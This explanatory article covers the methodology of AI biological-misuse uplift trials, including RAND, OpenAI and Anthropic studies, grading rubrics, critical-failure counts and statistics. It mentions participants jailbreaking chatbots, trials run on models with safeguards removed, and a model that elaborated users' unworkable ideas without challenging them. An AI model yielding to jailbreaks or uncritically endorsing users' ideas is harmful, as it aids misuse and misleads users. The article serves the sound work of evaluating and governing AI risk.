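# Written plans and hands-on tasks as endpoints in studies of AI misuse uplift

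## What an uplift study is and what its endpoint measures

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model helps people do a task. Researchers give one group of participants a model, usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and give another group no model. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare the results. The method is also used well outside security. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies, and the work they discussed included software engineering, medicine and biology. Seven of the 16 studies dealt with worst-case misuse, meaning whether a model could help an attacker.

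Biological misuse gets particular attention because AI companies have tied release decisions to it. Their published safety frameworks set thresholds that require stronger safeguards for a model that might give real help towards a biological weapon. Researchers cannot test for this directly because they will not ask volunteers to build a weapon. A study's endpoint, the outcome that researchers measure and compare between groups, therefore has to stop short of that. In a written-plan trial, participants write an attack plan or a laboratory protocol, and experts mark it. In a hands-on trial, participants carry out a physical task in a laboratory, and researchers check whether it worked.

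### How the comparison works

Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance compared with other available resources. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define it as the gain over "public tools alone" in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found just as easily gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. The word "uplift" presumes a gain, but a study may find none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "treatment effect" instead, because that term also covers harm and no change.

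Most studies randomly assign participants to one of two groups, or arms. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the chatbot might also be more motivated or better trained, and their success would be poor evidence about the model. In a large enough trial, random assignment spreads such differences fairly evenly between the arms. Unlike patients given a placebo in a drug trial, participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations of it may affect how they work. Researchers can still hide each participant's arm from the graders.

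The comparison group, or internet-only arm, has online resources but no AI model, while the assisted arm has both. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the internet serves as the baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot.

Keeping the internet-only arm free of AI has become difficult. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, adds that participants may consult a commercial chatbot after hours. Either kind of exposure would normally raise the arm's results and make the uplift look smaller than it is. To prevent this, some researchers allow only the kinds of resources that existed in 2023. Others block AI tools on the study's devices and network,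 as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 participants. A comparison with the internet of 2023 isolates the effect of AI more clearly, but fewer and fewer people are limited to those resources.

In misuse trials, the assisted arm often gets a model without its usual safeguards. Commercial chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, and a trial in which participants met only refusals would test the refusals more than the model's knowledge. Anthropic removed the safeguards in its own trials to assess the most the technology could do. This is part of what researchers call elicitation, getting a model to give the best help it can. The result therefore measures a capability that members of the public may not be able to reach with the released product.

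### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

Testing a model without human participants is far simpler. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is easy to repeat for every new model, and models have done very well on biology benchmarks. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It was still unclear whether a novice, someone with little or no laboratory experience, could use such a model to do work they could not otherwise do.

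One difficulty is that experts write the benchmark questions, using the right terms and including only the relevant details, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. According to METR, a trial measures the combination of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. A disappointing result can therefore come from a weak model or from participants who have not learned to use a strong one well. Participants may get better with practice even if the model stays the same.

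In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model. This shows that a failure is possible, but there is no comparison group, so it cannot measure how much better an ordinary user would do with the model than without it.

### From advice to harm

Several steps separate a model's advice from real harm. The model gives an answer, which may be right or wrong. The participant has to understand it, catch its mistakes and think of the next question. Many such exchanges lead to a plan. Someone then has to carry out the plan by handling equipment, noticing when something has failed and trying again. Causing real harm also takes materials, persistence, avoiding detection and success at one stage after another. Help with an early step contributes to harm only to the extent that the person can complete the later ones.

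| Endpoint | Where it cuts the chain | What researchers record | What they leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | After the model's advice | Correct answers by the model | Whether a person can obtain, understand and use the advice |
| Marked document | After the written plan | Experts' marks against a rubric, or scoring guide | Whether the writer understood the plan and could carry it out |
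| Completed laboratory task | After physical execution | Whether the product meets a standard fixed in advance | Obtaining materials, joining the stages together, and everything between a laboratory result and harm |

Scores in a written-plan trial can be mistaken for observed success. Gupta and colleagues asked experts to score each stage of a plan for accuracy and completeness, and to estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, the chance that the stage would succeed. That percentage is a prediction based on the written plan, since nobody attempted the stage. Participants can also copy out a fluent answer without understanding it, so the plan may not reflect its writer's understanding. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns in general terms that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity".

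A hands-on trial observes what participants can do instead of predicting it from a written plan. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "real uplift" for this kind of result, as distinct from uplift in knowledge. They see a large gap between describing a dangerous design and executing it, especially for people without relevant expertise.

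Hands-on tasks show what participants can do, but they cover less than written plans. For safety, participants work on a proxy task, which is harmless but needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one, usually in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. A written plan can cover the whole route from acquiring materials to an attack, while a laboratory task covers a short stretch of it, so a hands-on trial does not simply extend a written-plan trial by one step. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed cautioned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on pathways that nobody studied. Written plans and hands-on tasks are both what medicine calls surrogate endpoints, outcomes measured in place of the one that matters because they are easier or quicker to observe.

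### Knowing that and knowing how

A written endpoint misses more when more of the work is hard to write down. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the difference with swimming. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner now has a true answer to the question of how to swim, but may still be unable to do it.

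Ryle concluded that knowing facts, however many, is not the same as having a skill. His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. Many of them add that a person must grasp the fact in a practical way, which the learner at the poolside has not done. Philosophers still disagree about this, but uplift researchers can leave the question open, because on either view the learner fails the swimming test and could have passed a written one.

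Tacit knowledge is practical skill and judgement that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing. Anthropic's laboratory examples include the subtle visual signs that a reaction has reached the right moment, and received wisdom, such as parts of a procedure that nobody wrote into the protocol. A chatbot could explain an unwritten tip if it has come across it somewhere, but recognising the right moment may take practice even with good instructions.

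Opinions differ on how high a barrier tacit knowledge is. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI makes a significant difference if the hard part is finding information, and much less of one if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, argues that risk assessments often overestimate explicit knowledge and underestimate both tacit knowledge and the work of fitting the stages together. Revill and Jefferson, however, find that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, so the barrier is not fixed.

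Hands-on trials can partly settle how much tacit knowledge matters, and for this question the internet-only arm is as informative as the assisted arm. If novices with only a search engine complete a task, then tacit knowledge was not much of an obstacle to that task, however much the model helped novices in the assisted arm.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose a trial puts 50 novices in each arm, and 5 succeed in the internet-only arm and 10 in the assisted arm. The success rates are 10 percent and 20 percent, a difference of 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate in the assisted arm divided by the success rate in the internet-only arm, is 2. Looking at both the difference and the ratio is useful because a risk ratio of 2 could also describe a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent or from 40 percent to 80 percent.

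Some papers report an odds ratio, which is the ratio of successes to failures in one group divided by the same ratio in the other. Here it is (10/40) ÷ (5/45), or 2.25. The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, and readers easily confuse the two. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology problems that participants solved on a computer, reports that novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 3.4.

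With 50 people in an arm, chance alone could produce a gap of five successes. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated trials. For the risk ratio in the invented trial, the usual approximation is

exp( ln 2 ± 1.96 × √(1/10 − 1/50 + 1/5 − 1/50) ),

which gives a range from 0.74 to 5.4. The range includes 1, the value for no effect, so the researchers would report no statistically significant difference. They would not have shown that the model is useless. Their data fit a slight hindrance, and they also fit a fivefold gain. With the same success rates and 500 people in each arm, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.7.

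A credible interval looks like a confidence interval but has a more natural interpretation. Given the data, a 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model and prior assumptions hold. Hong and colleagues used credible intervals when pooling their results across several tasks.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true success rates were 10 and 20 percent, a trial with 50 people per arm would reach significance less than 30 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 200 people per arm. When a small trial does find a significant effect, the published estimate tends to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large gap between the arms reaches significance.

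Task difficulty matters as much as the number of participants. If 45 of the 50 people in the internet-only arm succeed, even a perfect score in the assisted arm yields a risk ratio of only 1.11. Because of this ceiling effect, Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. But such a task may also be too hard for the assisted arm, producing a floor effect, in which so few people succeed in either arm that the trial cannot distinguish a useful model from a useless one.

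Floor effects become more likely the further along the chain the endpoint lies. If the 5 and 10 successes in the invented trial were adequate written plans, and one in five people with an adequate plan could carry it out without further help from the model at the bench, we would expect one person in the internet-only arm and two in the assisted arm to finish. The risk ratio would still be 2, but the difference would shrink to 2 percentage points, and 80 percent power would require more than 1,100 people per arm. With 200 per arm, a written-plan trial would probably show significant uplift and a hands-on trial of the same model probably would not, although both results would be correct.

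## Trials that grade plans for a whole attack

The broadest written-plan trials cover a whole biological attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it. The first two were published in early 2024 and used models from 2023, so their findings no longer describe current AI. The trials are still useful because refusals and team composition affected the results at least as much as the information the models could supply.

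### RAND and OpenAI, 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND describe a trial in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with LLMs. Four fictional scenarios set the attackers' aims, target and resources; one involved a doomsday cult and another a private military company. Three teams, assigned at random, worked on each scenario. One of the three had only the internet, and each of the others also had one of two unnamed LLMs available in summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

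Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists scored biological feasibility and the security experts scored operational feasibility. They first scored alone, then met for two days, heard the reasons behind the lowest and highest marks for each plan, and submitted final scores. The researchers combined the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score by taking the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which gives a plan with uneven scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

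| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have occurred by chance about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

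Scores varied much more between teams than between arms, and with only one internet-only team per scenario, a single unusual team could shift the result. In scenario 4, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise and received the lowest score in its arm. Without that scenario, the teams with an LLM would have trailed by 0.56 points instead of 0.22. Mouton and colleagues calculated that their trial could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would require a sample ten times as large. Their result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from these models, but they could easily have missed a modest one.

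Three extra teams, all with an LLM, worked on scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or LLMs, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Judging by its chat logs, it seems to have scored well because it read academic papers carefully, with very little help from the model. It finished late, so only four adjudicators marked its plan and the panel never discussed it. Discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and a similar reduction would have put this plan below the best plan from the regular teams.

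LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more freely, but it was slow to use, and several teams spent time checking its answers. The researchers gave every team guidance on jailbreaking but did not test any model without safeguards. The trial therefore measured how much help determined users could get from two public chatbots in 2023, which may have been much less than the models could have given without safeguards.

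For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4, then the company's leading model. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. Participants had up to five hours and typically finished in about three.

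Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would put together a complete route to any one weapon. Unlike RAND's teams, participants therefore did not have to make the stages fit together. A Gryphon expert scored each answer's accuracy and completeness from 1 to 10 against a rubric, without knowing which arm the answer came from, and a second expert confirmed the scores. Accuracy meant including the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out.

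Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant under the strict standard OpenAI used because it was running many tests. If it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. On almost every task, more participants with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, a level OpenAI considered more worrying, but these differences weren't significant either. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

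Students gained less than experts, which could reflect less knowledge of biology, a less helpful model or both. The trial cannot separate these explanations because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. A text search found refusals in about 10 percent of student conversations and 1 percent of expert conversations, though a few of these were technical errors that looked like refusals. Students also spent a lot of time trying to get round the safeguards. Neither group had the best help GPT-4 could give, because OpenAI switched off web browsing and data analysis for security reasons.

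OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance is the right test. The usual standard guards against false alarms, but in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good reason to run larger trials, or to act before the evidence is conclusive, but it does not make a gain of 0.88 points any more certain. OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

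### Anthropic's acquisition-plan trial and the Opus 4 decision

Few companies followed with their own trials. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI companies, listed a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. It evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

Anthropic reported its trial in the *System Card* (2025), the safety document it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each arm had 8 to 10 people, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. One arm had only basic internet resources. The others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed, along with its extended thinking mode and research tools. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps of acquisition.

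The internet-only arm averaged 25 percent of the available marks (plus or minus 13 points, according to Anthropic). Participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent (plus or minus 11), and those with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent (plus or minus 13). Anthropic divides these averages by the internet-only average and reports uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. These are ratios of marks, not risk ratios. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so nobody succeeded by that standard. Anthropic later reported that plans written with a Claude 4 model contained substantially fewer of these failures.

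Anthropic used the ratio to help decide how strict the models' safeguards should be. Its safety policy at the time required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. According to the company's threat analysis, a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would add significantly to it. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

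The trial's small size supports that caution. If the internet-only arm had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.86, above the lower threshold. One of that arm's nine participants scoring 27 points lower would have caused this. The upper threshold of 5 was subject to a ceiling effect. With the internet-only arm at 25 percent, even perfect plans from everyone in the assisted arm would have given a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached 5. A ratio of scores is a poor basis for a fixed threshold when it depends so much on how well a few people do without the model.

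The trial was also only part of the evidence. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the acquisition pathway, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 also did better than its predecessor on long virology tasks done without a human participant. In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action", and said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included tighter security and automated filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous biological information. Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower ASL-2 level, though trial participants had used an early version of it that was probably less capable than the one released.

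In its 2025 essay on biological risk, Anthropic presented these results as an update to RAND's and pointed to the improvement in models since 2023. Better models probably explain much of the difference. Under Deloitte's current rubric, the ratio for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53, so the ratio rose with each stronger model under the same marking scheme. But Anthropic had also removed the safeguards that frustrated RAND's teams, hired different kinds of participants and had the plans marked differently. The difference between the two trials therefore does not measure how far models had advanced.

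### Catastrophic scenarios in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as possibly able to help with known weapons, and applied safeguards accordingly. Its trials of whole plans moved on to the harder question of whether a model could help trained scientists develop something new with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, reports a trial with ten PhD-level biologists who had no background in biological weapons or defence. Each had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan with help from a version of the model that had no safeguards and could search the web. Several outside experts graded each plan independently.

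Anthropic would have considered the capability notable if even one plan had been clearly better than those from earlier models and graders had found it both substantially uplifted and credible to execute. No plan met this standard. The best ones still contained technical gaps that specialists noticed, and the graders found the overall results consistent with earlier models. They also found that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it, which can make a plan longer and more detailed without bringing it closer to working.

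Anthropic describes no internet-only arm in this trial, so graders estimated how much the model had contributed to each plan without seeing what similar biologists could write without it. "Uplift" here is an expert's opinion about a document, whereas in the 2025 trial it was a difference between groups. The trial can still show whether people with the model reach a dangerous standard, which is arguably what matters most for a release decision. But if a plan had reached that standard, the trial could not have shown whether its author needed the model.

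In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists worked with Mythos Preview and rated its uplift themselves. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. Unlike the ten biologists, these specialists could consistently produce scenarios they considered largely feasible. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies expertise people already have. That is plausible, but the specialists were rating scenarios they had helped to create, while outsiders graded the biologists' plans.

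The scenario trial for Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, used five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced LLM user, a mix close to the one RAND had chosen three years earlier. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. All five teams also chose the same general class of agent, so the trial provided less evidence about other routes than the number of teams suggests. Unlike the scenario trial, a parallel chemical trial had a comparison group, with seven PhD chemists using the model and three using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift in the chemical trial, but three people is a very small baseline.

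The strongest signal from Mythos 5 came in a planning exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists, each paired with an LLM expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic said this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. When the company repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three general ones, the specialists scored slightly higher. Anthropic notes, however, that graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. With so few teams, the reversal may be due to chance. Anthropic describes no team working without the model in either exercise, so neither measured the advantage specialists would have had without AI.

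Anthropic's list of evaluations for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, no longer includes the catastrophic-scenario trial. The company says it may skip laborious work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance frontier capabilities. For Mythos 5.1 it relied more on expert panels, and for the first time it asked its own science fellows to try designing a harmful agent. The fellows' plans were rated only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in their protocols and operational planning.

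### How far to trust the grades

A plan can score well even if it contains an error that would make the whole attack fail, because most rubrics award marks for each part and add them up. A plan that gets nine of ten equally weighted steps right earns 90 percent, even if the error in the remaining step makes it useless. Plans in the Opus 4 arm averaged 63 percent, although every one contained a critical failure. The average therefore shows how much of the plan participants got right, but gives little idea of how likely it was to work.

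Graders have tried to build this dependence into the score. OpenAI's rubric gave no marks for later steps in a section if an earlier one was missing. RAND's geometric mean accounted for the dependence only partially, because its scale started at 1. A plan with flawless operations (9) and entirely unworkable biology (1) would still receive a viability score of 3, which on RAND's scale describes a plan that needs substantial revision. Counting critical failures separately, as Deloitte did for Anthropic, is more informative, but the result then depends heavily on which errors the graders call critical.

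Expert graders can also disagree widely. Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, so the mean of 2 matches none of their ratings. The experts may have applied different standards, or the model may have helped two of them and failed the third, since each developed their own scenario. Anthropic's design cannot distinguish between these explanations because each expert both used the model and rated it. Having several graders mark the same plans would at least show how much of the variation comes from the graders.

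Independent reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment agreed that the model probably remained below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but objected that the finding relied heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. They also wanted a third party to check the company's claims about chemical and biological risk, as outside groups had done for other kinds of risk. The small number of experts matters most when a result is close to a threshold. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have taken it as a sign of the higher capability if a third of the experts, or about five people on its panel, had given the model a 4. No expert did, so one or two harsher or more lenient graders would not have changed the conclusion, but they could easily change it when a result is closer.

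Discussion can bring graders closer together, as it did at RAND. The eight adjudicators there mostly agreed from the start and changed their scores only modestly, but the average drop of more than half a point was over twice the measured difference between the arms. This need not have biased the comparison, since the panel discussed plans from both arms. The drop does show that absolute scores depend on the grading procedure, which is a problem for anyone comparing them with a fixed danger threshold or with scores from another trial.

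Agreement among graders also does not show that their marks are accurate, because they may share a mistaken belief about what is difficult. Nobody will carry out the plans to see which ones work, so graders never find out which of their judgements were wrong. An unfamiliar approach that would have worked might lose marks because the rubric's writers had not thought of it.

Length and polish are another source of error in grading, and using a model increases both. OpenAI noticed that answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details, while participants with only the internet did not always write down everything they had found. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore have come from better note-taking. Hiding each participant's arm from the graders, as OpenAI did, prevents them from deliberately favouring one group, but they can still reward more thorough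 write-ups. The style of an answer may also reveal its arm.

Participants are no better at judging how much a model has helped them. In RAND's trial, the LLM B team in scenario 1 reported that it had obtained the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview found it most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. If so, reports of uplift would be least reliable from the novices whom a model is supposed to help most.

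Mouton and colleagues proposed dividing their two broad criteria into narrower questions, because two plans can both score 4 for biology for different reasons. Narrower questions are easier to mark consistently, and graders can look up the answers to some of them. Looking up answers is harder for a plan covering a whole attack, much of which depends on guesses about suppliers, police and luck, than for a protocol that reproduces a published laboratory procedure, where graders can compare each step with a method known to work.

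## Trials that grade written laboratory protocols

A laboratory protocol gives instructions for one technical procedure and, unlike an attack plan, does not cover targets, suppliers or release. If scientists have already published the procedure, graders can decide in advance which mistakes would make it fail, and count these critical failures separately from the protocol's score.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, both chose viral recovery as their task. Viral recovery means producing a working virus from genetic material, which takes knowledge that few biologists have.

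### Anthropic's virology trial

Anthropic has run its protocol trial with several models. For the round it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it recruited biologists with PhDs but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for recovering a challenging virus from synthetic DNA. The method was already in the scientific literature. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which has 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates, where an error would guarantee that the whole procedure failed.

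One arm had only the internet, and the others also had Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human participant, using software that let it search and use tools. An earlier round with Opus 4.5 had its own internet-only arm of 11 people and allowed four days, though participants still had 16 hours of working time.

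| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Mean critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with the internet only | 6 | about 11.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier round) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The internet-only figure is less certain than the others because Anthropic shows it in a chart without stating the number. The value of 11.6 comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, which also gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic gives 6.6. Even if 11.6 is slightly off, the internet-only and Mythos Preview arms differ by about seven failures, and Anthropic describes the assisted protocols as significantly better. Six people is a small comparison group, but one or two unusual participants are much less likely to explain a gap this wide than the gaps in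 the attack-plan trials.

The differences between models are less certain. Anthropic had already published the Opus 4.6 result in an earlier system card, so it did not randomly divide one pool of biologists between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The group using Opus 4.6 also did worse than the group using the older Opus 4.5, with one more critical failure on average. Anthropic suggests that the shorter deadline may explain some of this, and with ten people in each group, chance may too. The result therefore does not show that Opus 4.6 has less knowledge of virology than Opus 4.5.

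Nobody in the April round produced a complete protocol, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures. Protocols written with Mythos Preview were better on average than those written with the older Opus 4.6, but the best protocol from each model had two critical failures. The best result matters a good deal in a security assessment because an attacker needs only one working protocol.

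Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. Its five protocols had between three and five critical failures each, and they scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of protocols written by biologists using the same model. Five runs are too few to show that the biologists made no difference. But if the model can write a protocol of this quality without a biologist, scores in the assisted arm may mostly reflect the model's knowledge rather than what the biologists learned. Someone with no training might get a similar document from a model without safeguards, but they would be less able to find the mistakes in it.

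### Setting the threshold

In 2025, before the Opus 4.5 round, Anthropic registered two conditions, either of which it would treat as an important signal of growing capability. One was an assisted mean score more than twice the internet-only mean. The other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures (a quarter of the 18 gates) in the assisted arm. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first, with a ratio of 1.97, and missed the second, with an average of 5.8 failures by the count Anthropic published then.

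The ratio depended heavily on the comparison group. In the previous round, which tested Opus 4, participants had two days instead of four, and the internet-only arm scored lower. Dividing the assisted scores by the published ratios gives internet-only means of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 round and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 round, on a scale where 1 is full marks. Against the older group, Opus 4.5's score of 0.668 would have given a ratio of 2.4, well over the threshold. Anthropic was right to use the group that had the same four days, but a margin of 0.03 means little with 10 people in one arm and 11 in the other.

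With Opus 4.6, Anthropic tightened the second condition from 4.5 failures to 1.8, or 10 percent of the gates. It said the lower number better represents the bottlenecks people meet when they try to physically carry out a complex protocol. Mythos Preview's 4.3 failures would have met the old condition but were well above the new limit. For Mythos Preview, the company listed only the failure count as its benchmark and dropped the ratio of scores.

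There is a good argument for the stricter number. A protocol with four fatal errors is still far from working, and Anthropic had said when it announced the original thresholds that they were very conservative and might change. But setting a threshold in advance is supposed to stop a company from deciding what counts as worrying after it knows how capable its models are. Changing the threshold one model before it would have been crossed weakens that protection, even though Anthropic published the change before the Mythos Preview result. The practical consequences were probably small, because Anthropic already had safeguards against help with known weapons.

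The new threshold also uses only the assisted arm. If an internet-only arm averaged 1.5 failures and an assisted arm 1.6, the assisted arm would pass the threshold even though the model gave no uplift.

In a separate Anthropic trial with Opus 4.6, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows, with or without the model. Anthropic decided in advance that the result would be worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The assisted group scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. The ratio alone would have made the result look stronger than it was. Grading was also harder than in the virology trial because a novel workflow has no published version to check against.

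### What an average of critical failures implies

Every gate matters, so the chance of a flawless protocol can change far more than the average number of failures. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from the trial. Suppose that all 18 gates are equally easy to fail, and that failing one has no bearing on the others. If protocols have m failures on average, the chance of failing any one gate is m/18, and the chance of passing all of them is

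(1 − m/18)¹⁸.

| Mean critical failures | Chance of passing one gate | Chance of passing all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 63% | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,700 |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 76% | 0.7%, or 1 in 140 |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's threshold) | 90% | 15%, or 1 in 7 |

Reducing the average number of failures per protocol from 6.6 to 4.3 removes about a third of the errors and makes a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely. Reducing it from 4.3 to the threshold of 1.8 makes a flawless protocol about 20 times as likely again. Even at the threshold, six protocols in seven would contain at least one fatal error. The average would have to fall to about 0.7 for half of all protocols to be flawless.

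The rubric score can barely reflect this kind of change. In the figures that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6, participants using Opus 4 averaged 0.50 and those using Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, while critical failures fell from 8.4 to 6.6. Under the assumptions of the illustration, that fall makes a flawless protocol about 22 times as likely, but the chance is tiny in both cases, so the difference would matter little in practice. The same 0.02 rise in score would matter much more if critical failures fell from three to one.

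The score can get worse while the number of critical failures improves. Anthropic first reported a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures for the Opus 4.5 group. Its next report on the trial gave 0.61 and 5.6 for the same group.

Real failures are not independent, so the percentages in the table should not be read as estimates of how often people succeed. A participant who misunderstands the method early is likely to make related mistakes later. Some people are more careful than others, and a strict grader may fail a protocol at several gates for similar reasons. Failures therefore cluster in the weaker protocols, and flawless ones are more common than the average suggests. In the most extreme case, with an average of 4.3, 24 percent of protocols would fail every gate and the other 76 percent would pass them all.

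Differences in difficulty between gates have the opposite effect. If everyone fails the same four gates and passes the other 14, the average number of failures is four and nobody writes a flawless protocol. This could easily happen when all the participants rely on one model, because they will all encounter the same gaps in its answers. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone fit this explanation, since their failures ranged only from three to five, but five runs cannot establish it. Results for each gate would show whether it is correct, but Anthropic reports only totals, and publishing a list of the steps that models get wrong could be hazardous.

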